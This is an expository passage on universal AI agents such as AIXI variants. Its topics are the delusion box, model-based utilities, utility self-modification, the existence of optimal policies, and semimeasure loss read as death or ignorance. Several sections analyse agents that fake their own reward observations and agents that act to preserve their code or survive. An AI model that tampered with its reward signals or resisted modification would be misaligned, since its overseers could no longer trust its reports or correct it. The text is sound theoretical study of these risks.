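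Noise is a problem for an agent that maximises entropy, because a fair coin is unpredictable on every toss. Such an agent can toss it forever without learning anything useful. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define an agent that maximises information gain instead. This measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in:

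$$\sum_\nu w_{\text{new}}(\nu)\,\log_2\frac{w_{\text{new}}(\nu)}{w_{\text{old}}(\nu)}.$$

Here $w_{\text{old}}(\nu)$ and $w_{\text{new}}(\nu)$ are the probabilities the agent gives to environment $\nu$ before and after the observation.

Suppose the agent can toss either a coin it knows is fair or a suspicious coin, which is equally likely to be fair or two-headed.

| Coin | Entropy of the next toss | Expected information gain |
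| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 1 bit | 0 |
| Suspicious | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |

Tails would prove the suspicious coin fair, and heads would make it more likely to be two-headed. Either result on the fair coin would leave the agent's beliefs unchanged. The information-seeking agent therefore tosses the suspicious coin, while the entropy-seeking agent tosses the fair one. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids inescapable traps.

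### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau study what happens when their four agents can change their observations before receiving them. They model this with a delusion box, which stands for any mechanism that allows such tampering. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

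The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get without using it. Then using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $p\,\bar r+(1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r=0.5$ the threshold is 2/3, and for $\bar r=0.9$ it is about 0.91. The agent might start even sooner, because the bounds assume that if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and not trying earns the maximum.

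The goal-seeking agent uses the box if faking success is faster than achieving it. Suppose its goal is to see the view from a mountaintop, which takes 10 steps to reach, while the box can show the view in one step. Each step of delay halves the value of the goal, so the agent uses the box when $p$ exceeds $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%.

The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output a simple sequence, which it can predict perfectly. Like the goal-seeking agent, it blinds itself to the world by doing this. The reward-seeking agent can replace just the reward and still see everything else.

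The box is of little use to the knowledge-seeking agent. It knows what its own program will make the box show, so it learns nothing from the faked observations about the environment behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard replies that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised, and that designers need a solution that works for agents with many different purposes.

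Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments" for "statements". Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists, but an agent that stops exploring early might never become that confident. Their statement about knowledge-seeking is also weaker than the conclusion they draw from it. It covers only an agent that already knows its true environment, and it rules out only *consistent* use of the box. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly, but they do not prove it.

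So far the agents lose nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. An optimal reward-seeking agent then gets a reward of 1 for exactly as long as it keeps its original code, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma because, to watch for threats, it must observe a world it cannot fully predict. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but it learns nothing from survival alone, so it continues to explore.

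### Utilities that depend on more than observations

A history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a history utility does not have to take a faked observation at face value. Hibbard proposes calculating utility in two stages. The agent first finds the model $\hat q$ that best explains its history, taking into account both how well the model fits and how simple it is:

$$\hat q=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

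It then works out what is probably happening inside that model, and averages the utility over the possibilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\hat q)\,u_{\hat q}(h,z),$$

where $z$ is a possible sequence of internal states of the model, including states the agent never observes.

For example, suppose an agent looks after a plant that it sees through a camera. According to its model, the plant survives the next step with probability 0.99 if the agent waters it and 0.7 if not. The agent has time either to water the plant or to set a delusion box to show a healthy plant. If its utility is 1 whenever it sees a healthy plant, it uses the box. If its utility is the probability that the plant is alive, it waters the plant, which is worth 0.99. Using the box is worth only 0.7, because the agent remembers switching it on and so learns nothing from the picture.

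Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can be confident that they are resting in the kitchen when he cannot see or hear them, and watching a film does not change his beliefs about them.

The difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests describing the things that matter, for instance with text or images, and having the agent look for matching structures in its model. If the agent finds no match, it fails or has to keep searching. He accepts that this won't work in arbitrary environments and supports the method with examples instead of a proof for a broad class of agents.

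The agent also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than self-delusion, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but it is less reassuring for an agent whose model is wrong only about the few things its utility depends on.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong led to a different proposal. Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, suggested replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility on its actions and observations. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that such a utility still depends only on what the agent can see and do. It could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the rule. Mennen's agent instead has a utility $U(q,a_{1:m})$ that depends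 on the program $q$ that generates the world and on the agent's actions over a lifetime of $m$ steps. It chooses its actions to maximise

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a_{1:m}),$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits and the sum covers the programs that fit the history so far. Since these programs are deterministic, $q$ and the actions together determine everything that happens, whether or not the agent observes it.

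Suppose two programs fit everything a medical agent has seen. In one, the patient has recovered, and $U=1$. In the other, the patient is still ill but the monitor is stuck on "recovered", and $U=0$. If the first program is one bit shorter, the agent gives it a probability of 2/3, so the agent's expected utility is 2/3. An agent whose utility depended only on the monitor would assign a utility of 1.

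We can also describe Mennen's agent with an ordinary history utility, as Heinisch pointed out in the discussion under Mennen's post. After Mennen's correction, the formula is the average of $U$ over the programs that fit the history:

$$u(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a_{1:m})}{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}}.$$

In the medical example, this gives the history a utility of 2/3. The utility of a history now depends on the agent's prior beliefs, as it does for Hibbard's agent and the knowledge-seeking agent.

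Mennen claims that this agent is in no danger of deluding itself, because $U$ only has to compute everything that happens in a program and decide how desirable it is. Heinisch replies that someone still has to specify which programs contain a delusion box, so the same problem remains in a different form. This objection seems right, because the formula lets a designer express a preference for real recoveries over faked ones but doesn't give a way to recognise a recovery in an arbitrary program. Evidence can't always help either, because if the two medical programs predict the same observations whatever the agent does, their relative weights will never change.

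*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops the idea further for learning agents. It uses a reward that is not a function of the observation history and derives a bound on how much value the agent loses while it learns. One motivating example is a woman who donates to a charity that fights malaria in countries she never sees.

### When the utility itself changes

The proof that an agent keeps to its plans assumed that its utility function stays the same. Heinisch also considers an agent whose utility function is stored in memory that someone could overwrite, so the agent has a utility function $u_k$ at each step $k$. In general, $u_k$ and $u_{k+1}$ could be completely different. A discount matrix is the special case $u_k=\sum_{t\ge k}d^k_tr_t$, where only the weights $d^k_t$ change from step to step.

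Heinisch compares three ways such an agent could plan:

- Agent 1 judges the whole future by its current utility function and acts as if it will keep it.
- Agent 2 judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- Agent 3 judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end.

Agent 1 is naive in the economists' sense. A reader of the post proposed another agent, Agent 4, which judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its later choices using its later utility functions. Agent 4 is therefore the sophisticated agent of the previous section.

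An example from the same discussion separates them. An agent chooses A or B at each of two steps, and someone changes its utility function in between:

| Actions | AA | AB | BA | BB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility at step 1 | 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility at step 2 | −1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 1 chooses A because it plans to choose A again, for a utility of 10. At step 2, its new utility function makes it choose B instead, and the result is worth −1 by its original utility function. Agent 4 foresees this change and chooses B at both steps, for a utility of 1. Agent 3 takes the same actions as Agent 1, but deliberately, because AB will be worth 10 to it at the end. Agent 2 does the same as Agent 3 because all the utility in this example arrives after the second action.

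A fixed utility function would have given AA and a utility of 10, so foresight recovers only a small part of the loss here.

The differences are more serious if the agent can influence its future utility function. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit, a test case in which an agent can have maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same default action. In Heinisch's version, the simpleton gets a new utility function that gives every possible future the maximum value.

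Suppose utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent expects 0.8 per step if it refuses. If it accepts, it loses 0.5 at the current step and gets 1 at each of the $n$ remaining steps by the new function. The simpleton's actions would be worth only 0.1 per step by the agent's current function.

- Agent 1 refuses because of the immediate loss. Without that loss it would be indifferent, because it does not foresee that it will act differently as a simpleton.
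- Agent 2 accepts if $0.2n>0.5$, which means if at least three steps remain.
- Agent 3 accepts, since the simpleton's utility function is the one that counts in the end.
- Agent 4 refuses, because by its current utility function it would lose 0.5 now and 0.7 at every later step.

Heinisch rejected Agent 1 as inconsistent and Agent 3 because it would accept such offers whenever it could, then invited readers to find flaws in the remaining option, Agent 2. One reader replied that Agent 2 would try to acquire utility functions that are easy to satisfy. The gambit offers it such a function, and Agent 2 declines only when it would have to give up too much for the time it has left.

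*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the ability to modify itself is harmless to an agent if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the modification and judges them by its current utility function. Agent 1 does not anticipate the consequences, Agent 3 does not judge them by its current utility function, and Agent 2 does so only for the current step. The condition therefore favours Agent 4.

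An agent that meets both requirements can still accept some versions of the gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry describes the offer as a reward larger than any the agent could get otherwise, and notes that a utility-maximising agent would accept it. The agent accepts because its current utility function already counts the payment as a gain. Similarly, a reward-seeking agent with geometric weights can refuse to let anyone replace its utility function and still use the delusion box, because that function values a faked reward as much as a real one.

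## When an optimal policy exists, and what happens when predictions stop

An agent with a fixed history utility has no reason to abandon an optimal policy, but it may not have one. Wyeth and Hutter show that their utility-based version of AIXI has an optimal policy if its utility function $u$ is continuous and never negative. They say their model covers the agents of Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau. That seems right for the utility functions, but not for horizons that move forward with the agent, because a single $u$ can't describe an objective that changes at every step.

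### Continuous utilities

A utility is continuous if longer and longer beginnings of a history pin down its value ever more closely. Formally, for every endless history $\omega$ with first $n$ steps $\omega_{1:n}$,

$$u(\omega)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega'\text{ starts with }\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega'\text{ starts with }\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega').$$

The infimum is the worst that could still happen after $n$ steps, and the supremum is the best.

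| Utility of an endless history | Continuous? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted sum of bounded rewards | yes | later rewards can add only the remaining weight |
| $\gamma^t$ if the first streak of two 1s ends at step $t$, and 0 if there is no streak | yes | a late streak is worth almost nothing |
| 1 if there is ever a streak, otherwise 0 | no | after any number of steps without a streak, both values are still possible |
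| The smallest reward ever received | no | a 0 can follow any run of 1s |
| Long-run average reward | no | no finite beginning affects it |

Wyeth and Hutter give an example with no optimal policy, using the same payoffs as the earlier undiscounted environment. First acting at step $t$ is worth $1-\frac1t$, so acting later is always better, but waiting forever is worth 0. The utility is not continuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, because after any finite wait the agent could still get almost 1.

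### Why continuity gives a best policy

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for discounted rewards by treating policies as points in a space, where two policies are close if they first differ at a late step. With finitely many actions and percepts, this space is compact, which means that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the space. The discounted value is a continuous function of the policy, and a continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum, so some policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument for any continuous utility.

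We can write out the argument using $\delta_n$, the largest uncertainty about utility that can remain after $n$ steps. This is the largest gap, over all histories of length $n$, between the utilities of the best and worst continuations. For discounted rewards between 0 and 1, $\delta_n$ is the total discount weight after step $n$.

If $u$ is continuous, $\delta_n$ goes to zero. Otherwise, for some $\varepsilon>0$, there would be histories of every length with a gap of at least $\varepsilon$. Every beginning of such a history also has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$. Since there are finitely many histories of each length, we could build an infinite history whose finite beginnings all have a gap of at least $\varepsilon$, and $u$ would not be continuous there.

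Now let $V^*$ be the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds, and choose policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ such that $\pi_j$ is worth at least $V^*-\frac1j$. The selection argument from the proof that equilibria exist gives a policy $\pi$ that, for every $n$, agrees on the first $n$ steps with some $\pi_j$ where $j\ge n$. Two policies that agree for $n$ steps differ in value by at most $\delta_n$, so

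$$V^\pi\ \ge\ V^*-\frac1n-\delta_n\qquad\text{for every }n.$$

The right-hand side approaches $V^*$, so $\pi$ is a best policy.

In the failure case, $\pi_j$ could be "act at step $j$". These policies converge to "never act", but $\delta_n$ stays at 1, and the value drops from almost 1 for large $j$ to 0 for the limit policy.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. If an agent's utility is the smallest reward it ever receives, its utility function is discontinuous, but it still has an optimal policy when there are finitely many possible rewards. Its utility can jump up in the limit. For example, a run of 1s followed by a 0 has utility 0 however long the run is, but an endless run of 1s has utility 1. Its utility can't jump down in the limit, and only downward jumps can leave an agent without an optimal policy.

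### Utilities with no upper limit

With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility has an upper bound. Once $\delta_n$ is below 1, $u$ varies by less than 1 across the continuations of each of the finitely many histories of length $n$. A utility without an upper bound therefore needs either infinitely many possible percepts or a discontinuity. An example of the first is the number shown on a screen, and an example of the second is the number of steps before a lamp first lights up, with 0 if it never does.

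De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that such utilities make it impossible to choose between policies, under three assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description.
- The utility depends only on the percepts.
- The utility is computably unbounded. This means that a program can guarantee a minimum utility for some finite sequences of percepts, whatever follows them, and that these guarantees include arbitrarily large numbers.

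The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is undefined for every policy.

For example, if environment $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and utility $2^n$, each environment adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. Probabilities of $4^{-n}$ would make this sum finite, but de Blanc shows that no computable rate of decrease is enough in general.

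The proof uses $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs on a list prints. For each program that prints a number, de Blanc builds an environment that repeats the percepts the agent has already seen and then shows percepts worth at least that number. A fixed procedure turns the program into a description of this environment, so the environment's probability has a computable lower bound. Since $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often, infinitely many of these environments have a utility larger than one divided by their probability. Each adds at least 1 to the expected utility sum, so the sum can't converge.

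These environments show the same percepts whatever the agent does, so they contribute the same infinitely many terms to every policy. They also fit the whole history so far, so evidence never makes them less probable.

De Blanc thinks a bounded utility may be the simplest solution. The designer could also consider fewer environments, or use a utility that no program can compute, such as de Blanc's example, the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts. The expected complexity is finite if the $i$-th program on the list has probability $2^{-i}$, because the complexity of that program's output grows only about as fast as $\log i$. The utility could also depend on something other than percepts. De Blanc calls the assumption that it depends only on percepts the most questionable in the paper, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the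 families themselves.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The existence argument applies to histories that never end, but some hypotheses in AIXI's mixture predict only finitely many percepts. For example, a program could output the percept 1 for 100 steps, then search for an odd perfect number and output another percept only if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so it is also unknown whether the program would ever output a 101st percept.

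AIXI can't exclude programs that stop producing percepts. To approximate the mixture, a machine has to be able to list the hypotheses, and no algorithm can determine which programs produce percepts forever, because a general test would solve the halting problem.

When a hypothesis stalls, some probability goes missing from the mixture. Suppose hypotheses with a total weight of 0.6 predict percept A, hypotheses with a weight of 0.3 predict percept B, and hypotheses with a weight of 0.1 predict nothing. The probabilities of the next percept then add up to 0.9. A rule whose probabilities can fall short of 1 like this is a semimeasure, and the missing part is its semimeasure loss:

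$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

In this example the loss is 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that any policy and semimeasure together determine exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. In that distribution, the probability that a history ends at a given point equals the probability the semimeasure loses there. The mathematics doesn't determine what an ending means for the agent.

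### Stopping as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They also note that a semimeasure can represent any sequence of death probabilities.

On this reading, finite histories need utilities of their own. If $P(h)$ is the probability that the history ends at exactly $h$, the value of a policy is

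$$\sum_{h\text{ finite}}P(h)\,u(h)\;+\;\text{the contribution of the endless histories}.$$

For an agent that collects rewards, the natural choice for $u(h)$ is the discounted sum of the rewards it received before the end. Martin and colleagues prove that, with this choice, stopping has the same value as moving to a state where every later reward is 0.

Other choices are possible, but continuity restricts them. If an endless history is cut off at later and later points, the utilities of the resulting finite histories must approach the utility of the endless one. So stopping very late must have almost the same utility as never stopping. For example, a utility function that assigns 1 to surviving forever and 0 to stopping at any time is not continuous.

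Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death. The program that searches for an odd perfect number supports their doubt, because nothing in it describes a danger to the agent.

### Stopping as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter instead suppose that a history continues after a hypothesis stops predicting, but that the hypothesis gives no information about how. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so the agent has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning that probability.

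To get a single number from this set, they use the Choquet integral, which extends the usual expectation to probabilities that don't add up. For a non-negative utility it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db,$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability that $\nu$ guarantees to histories with a utility of at least $b$.

Suppose the lowest possible utility is 1, and a hypothesis assigns probability 0.5 to histories with utility 3 and 0.3 to histories with utility 1, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Utility is certain to be at least 1, so $\nu(u\ge b)=1$ for $b$ up to 1. For $b$ above 1 and up to 3, $\nu(u\ge b)=0.5$. The integral is therefore $1\times1+2\times0.5=2$. Assigning the remaining 0.2 to the lowest utility gives the same result, $0.5\times3+0.3\times1+0.2\times1=2$.

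In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over all the distributions in the set, so it values a history that stops as if the worst possible continuation followed.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the environment has a 1/2 chance of stopping before giving it. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes action 1 never risks stopping, so its value is $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots=1$ on either reading.

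An agent that always takes action 2 reaches the reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. If stopping is death, its value is

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2=\frac23,$$

so action 1 is better.

With the Choquet integral, the agent still gets the worst possible reward after the predictions stop. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst is 1, so the value is

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\left[2\cdot2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\right]=\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}+\sum_{t\ge1}4^{-t}=1+\frac13=\frac43.$$

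We can check this by averaging over the possible stopping points. The agent gets exactly $n$ rewards of 2 with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. The whole sequence, with 1s forever after those rewards, is worth $2(1-2^{-n})+2^{-n}=2-2^{-n}$. The average is $2-\left(\frac12+\frac18+\frac1{32}+\dots\right)=2-\frac23=\frac43$.

So an agent that treats stopping as ignorance takes action 2, because the worst it expects after a stop is a reward of 1 at every step, the same as action 1 gives.

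This depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible, even if the environment never gives them. If the lowest possible reward is $m$, always taking action 2 has value $\frac23+\frac23m$, which is more than 1 only if $m>\frac12$. With $m=0$ the value is 2/3, the same as on the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree on discounted rewards whenever the set of possible rewards is finite, contains 0, and has no negative members. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to what the agent has already received.

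The literature contains two other ways to handle predictions that stop. Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition of AIXI, which Leike and Hutter (2015) examine in *On the Computability of AIXI*, counts rewards only in histories that never end. Solomonoff normalisation ignores the hypotheses that have stopped and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

| Treatment of a stop | What follows it | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
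| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | nothing, but past rewards count | 1 | 2/3 |
| Choquet integral, rewards 1 and 2 | a reward of 1 forever | 1 | 4/3 |
| Choquet integral, rewards 0, 1 and 2 | a reward of 0 forever | 1 | 2/3 |
| Only endless histories count | nothing, and past rewards are lost | 1 | 0 |
| Normalisation | the agent assumes it never happens | 1 | 2 |

Leike and Hutter show that the original definition can make an agent choose badly. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Another gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$ and then nothing, but the environment continues forever. The original definition makes the agent choose $\varepsilon$, because the reward of 1 occurs only in a history that ends.

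### Shifting every reward by a constant

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward normally has no effect on behaviour, because it adds $c$ times the total weight to the value of every policy. If a history can end in death, the constant counts only for the steps the agent survives. In the perilous environment, those steps have a total weight of 1 if the agent always takes action 1, but an expected total weight of $\sum_t 2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=\frac13$ if it always takes action 2.

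| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 and 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

Subtracting more than 0.5 makes the risky action better, even though the rewards may all still be positive.

Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment and can take an action that leads to certain death. If no reward is negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent never takes a fatal action. If all rewards are negative, it always takes one. This is because death has value 0, which makes it the worst outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they run from −1 to 0. A designer can avoid this dependence on the reward range by adding an explicit death state, whose reward shifts along with the others.

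The Choquet integral also avoids this problem, because the value of the worst continuation shifts by the same amount as everything else. If the only possible rewards are −2 and −1, always taking action 2 is worth $\frac43-3=-\frac53$ and always taking action 1 is worth −2, so the agent takes action 2, as it did before the shift.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, since an agent that seeks to shut itself down would do so once it became capable enough. Such an agent would be dangerous in itself, and its designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to shut down.

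### What an agent learns from surviving

On the death reading, AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: the perilous environment, and a safe version in which action 2 always gives a reward of 2. Always taking action 2 is worth $\frac12\cdot\frac23+\frac12\cdot2=\frac43$, so the agent begins with action 2. Each survival halves the odds of the perilous hypothesis. After ten survivals, the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,025, but if it is true, the chance of dying at the next step is still 1/2.

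Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of the true, risky environment against its normalised version never rise on any history, and fall whenever the agent survives a risk. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the history it actually experiences, whatever the true chance is.

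AIXI can become certain that it won't die while still believing that a particular action would kill it. If that action is jumping off a cliff and AIXI never takes it, the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the hypothesis that it is safe predict the same percepts, so their relative odds stay the same.

### How computable the value is

A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising list of lower bounds that converges to it. The program need not compute how close the latest bound is. Limit computability is weaker because the program's approximations may go down as well as up as they converge.

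Wyeth and Hutter prove that the highest achievable Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the environment and the utility are both lower semicomputable and the utility is also non-negative and continuous. AIXI's mixture meets the condition on the environment.

The property depends on assigning missing predictions the lowest possible utility. Suppose utilities run from 1 to 3, and an hour of computing has shown that histories worth 3 have a probability of at least 0.6. The lower bound is then $0.6\times3+0.4\times1=2.2$. If another hour shows that histories worth 2 have a probability of at least 0.1, the bound rises to 2.3. New predictions can never lower the bound, because the calculation already values the remaining probability at 1, the lowest utility.

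The death reading doesn't guarantee this. If stopping were worth 2.5, the result of the same calculation would fall from 2.8 after the first hour to 2.75 after the second. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent with negative rewards, for which stopping is better than some continuations. The value is then not lower semicomputable in general.

Leike and Hutter had already investigated which policies a machine can approximate. AIXI's policy is not computable. If it were, an environment could simulate it, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent followed it, and give 1 forever after the agent deviated. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy, while its mixture would always assign deviating a value of at least this environment's prior weight. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

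Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary machine could approach it. Ties make this difficult. Good enough estimates eventually separate two actions with different values, but no finite calculation can confirm that two values are equal. An agent that accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids the problem. Leike and Hutter prove that such a version of AIXI is limit computable if it counts all the rewards it receives. If it counts only rewards in endless histories, it is not limit computable for some universal machines.

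Wyeth and Hutter's theorem doesn't improve this result, because Leike and Hutter need only limit computability of the value. Choosing an action also means comparing two values, and two rising lower bounds don't show which value is larger. After the agent has seen some percepts, its conditional value also involves dividing by the probability of the history, and the quotient may no longer be lower semicomputable. (The agent can skip this division, since it doesn't affect which policy is best.)

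The theorem does help with AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Lower semicomputable values make it possible to prove that AIXI*tl* converges, depending on the strength of its proof system.

These advantages don't show that the Choquet integral is the right way to value ignorance, and Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. An optimist could assign the missing probability to the best continuation, which would make always taking action 2 in the perilous environment worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise the probabilities instead. Leike shows that Solomonoff's normalisation preserves the relative probabilities of the possible next symbols and is limit computable. But it also sets the probability of stopping to zero, so if the perilous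 environment can kill the agent, the agent takes action 2 without accounting for that risk.

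## Turning history utilities into rewards, and what Markov rewards cannot express

Every continuous utility function on whole histories can be written as a discounted sum of rewards if each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Markov rewards cannot express some goals, even very simple ones.

### Paying out a utility in instalments

Take a continuous utility $u$ on endless histories, with finitely many possible actions and percepts. We want a constant $c$, weights $\gamma_t$ with a finite sum, and rewards $r_t$ between 0 and 1 that depend only on the first $t$ steps, such that for every history $\omega$

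$$u(\omega)=c+\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma_t\,r_t(\omega_{1:t}).$$

Let $m(\omega_{1:n})$ and $M(\omega_{1:n})$ be the infimum and supremum of the utilities still possible after $n$ steps, and call $m$ the guaranteed minimum. As before, $\delta_n$ is the largest gap between them over all histories of length $n$, and it goes to zero. We choose weights whose total after each step is at least the range still open:

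$$\Gamma_{n+1}=\sum_{t>n}\gamma_t\ \ge\ \delta_n\qquad\text{for every }n\ge0.$$

The weights $\gamma_t=\delta_{t-1}-\delta_t$ satisfy this with equality. They are never negative, because further steps can only narrow the range.

The constant $c$ is the guaranteed minimum before the first step. After that, we pay out the rest of the utility in instalments. Let $P_{n-1}$ be $c$ plus all payments before step $n$. The payment at step $n$ is as large as the guaranteed minimum and the step's weight allow:

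$$\gamma_n r_n=\min\big(\gamma_n,\ m(\omega_{1:n})-P_{n-1}\big).$$

(If $\gamma_n=0$, we set $r_n=0$.)

Suppose the utility is $1/T$ if a lamp first lights at step $T$, and 0 if it never does. After $n$ dark steps the utility can still be anything from 0 to $\frac1{n+1}$, so $\delta_n=\frac1{n+1}$ and the weights are $\frac1{t(t+1)}$. If the lamp lights at step 3, the payments are as follows:

| Step | Guaranteed minimum | Weight | Payment | Reward | Total paid |
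| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1 | 2/15 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/30 | 1/30 | 1 | 1/6 |

The total approaches 1/3, as it should. The reward is simply 1 at every step from the moment the lamp first lights.

To prove that the rule always works, we show that two things hold after every step $n$:

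$$P_n\le m(\omega_{1:n})\qquad\text{and}\qquad M(\omega_{1:n})-P_n\le\Gamma_{n+1}.$$

In words, the total reward assigned so far never exceeds the guaranteed minimum, and the remaining weights can cover the most that might still need to be added. Both conditions hold at the start, since $P_0=c$ and $\Gamma_1\ge\delta_0$. The first continues to hold because the guaranteed minimum never falls and no reward raises the total above it.

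The other inequality has two cases. If the reward brings the total up to the guaranteed minimum, the remaining reward is at most $M-m$, which is at most $\delta_n$ and so at most $\Gamma_{n+1}$. If the reward is instead the full weight $\gamma_n$, the upper bound on the remaining reward falls by at least $\gamma_n$ and the remaining weight falls by exactly $\gamma_n$, so the inequality still holds. So $u(\omega)-P_n$ always lies between 0 and $\Gamma_{n+1}$. Since $\Gamma_{n+1}$ goes to zero, the rewards add up to $u(\omega)$.

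Conversely, any sum of this form is continuous, because the terms after the first $n$ steps can add at most $\Gamma_{n+1}$, just as with ordinary discounted rewards. The utility "1 if the lamp ever lights" is not continuous, so no discounted sum equals it, even if each reward depends on the whole history so far.

Since the same bound says that $\delta_n$ cannot exceed $\Gamma_{n+1}$, the condition we imposed on the weights is necessary as well as sufficient. Geometric weights $b\gamma^t$, with any scale factor $b$, leave a total proportional to $\gamma^n$ after step $n$, so a fixed geometric discount works exactly when there is a number $C$ such that $\delta_n\le C\gamma^n$ for every $n$. A utility of $\gamma^T$ satisfies this bound, but the lamp utility does not for any $\gamma<1$, because $\frac1{n+1}$ shrinks more slowly than any geometric sequence.

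Wyeth and Hutter describe leaving rewards out of the percepts as a move beyond reinforcement learning. For continuous utilities this is a smaller step than it sounds, because an agent could calculate these rewards from its own history and maximise their sum. But the rewards may be no simpler than the utility. For example, if the utility is the smaller of two payouts, a first payout of 2 leaves the whole range of utilities possible, so the weight at step 1 can be zero, with the entire reward coming at step 2.

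The timing of the rewards also matters if a hypothesis may stop predicting. Suppose predictions stop just after the lamp lights at step 3. An agent that treats stopping as death and counts only the rewards it has received assigns a value of 1/12, while the Choquet integral gives the guaranteed minimum of 1/3. The two values agree when rewards can fall to 0 at any time, but here the rewards stay at 1 once the lamp has lit.

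### Two rooms and two buttons

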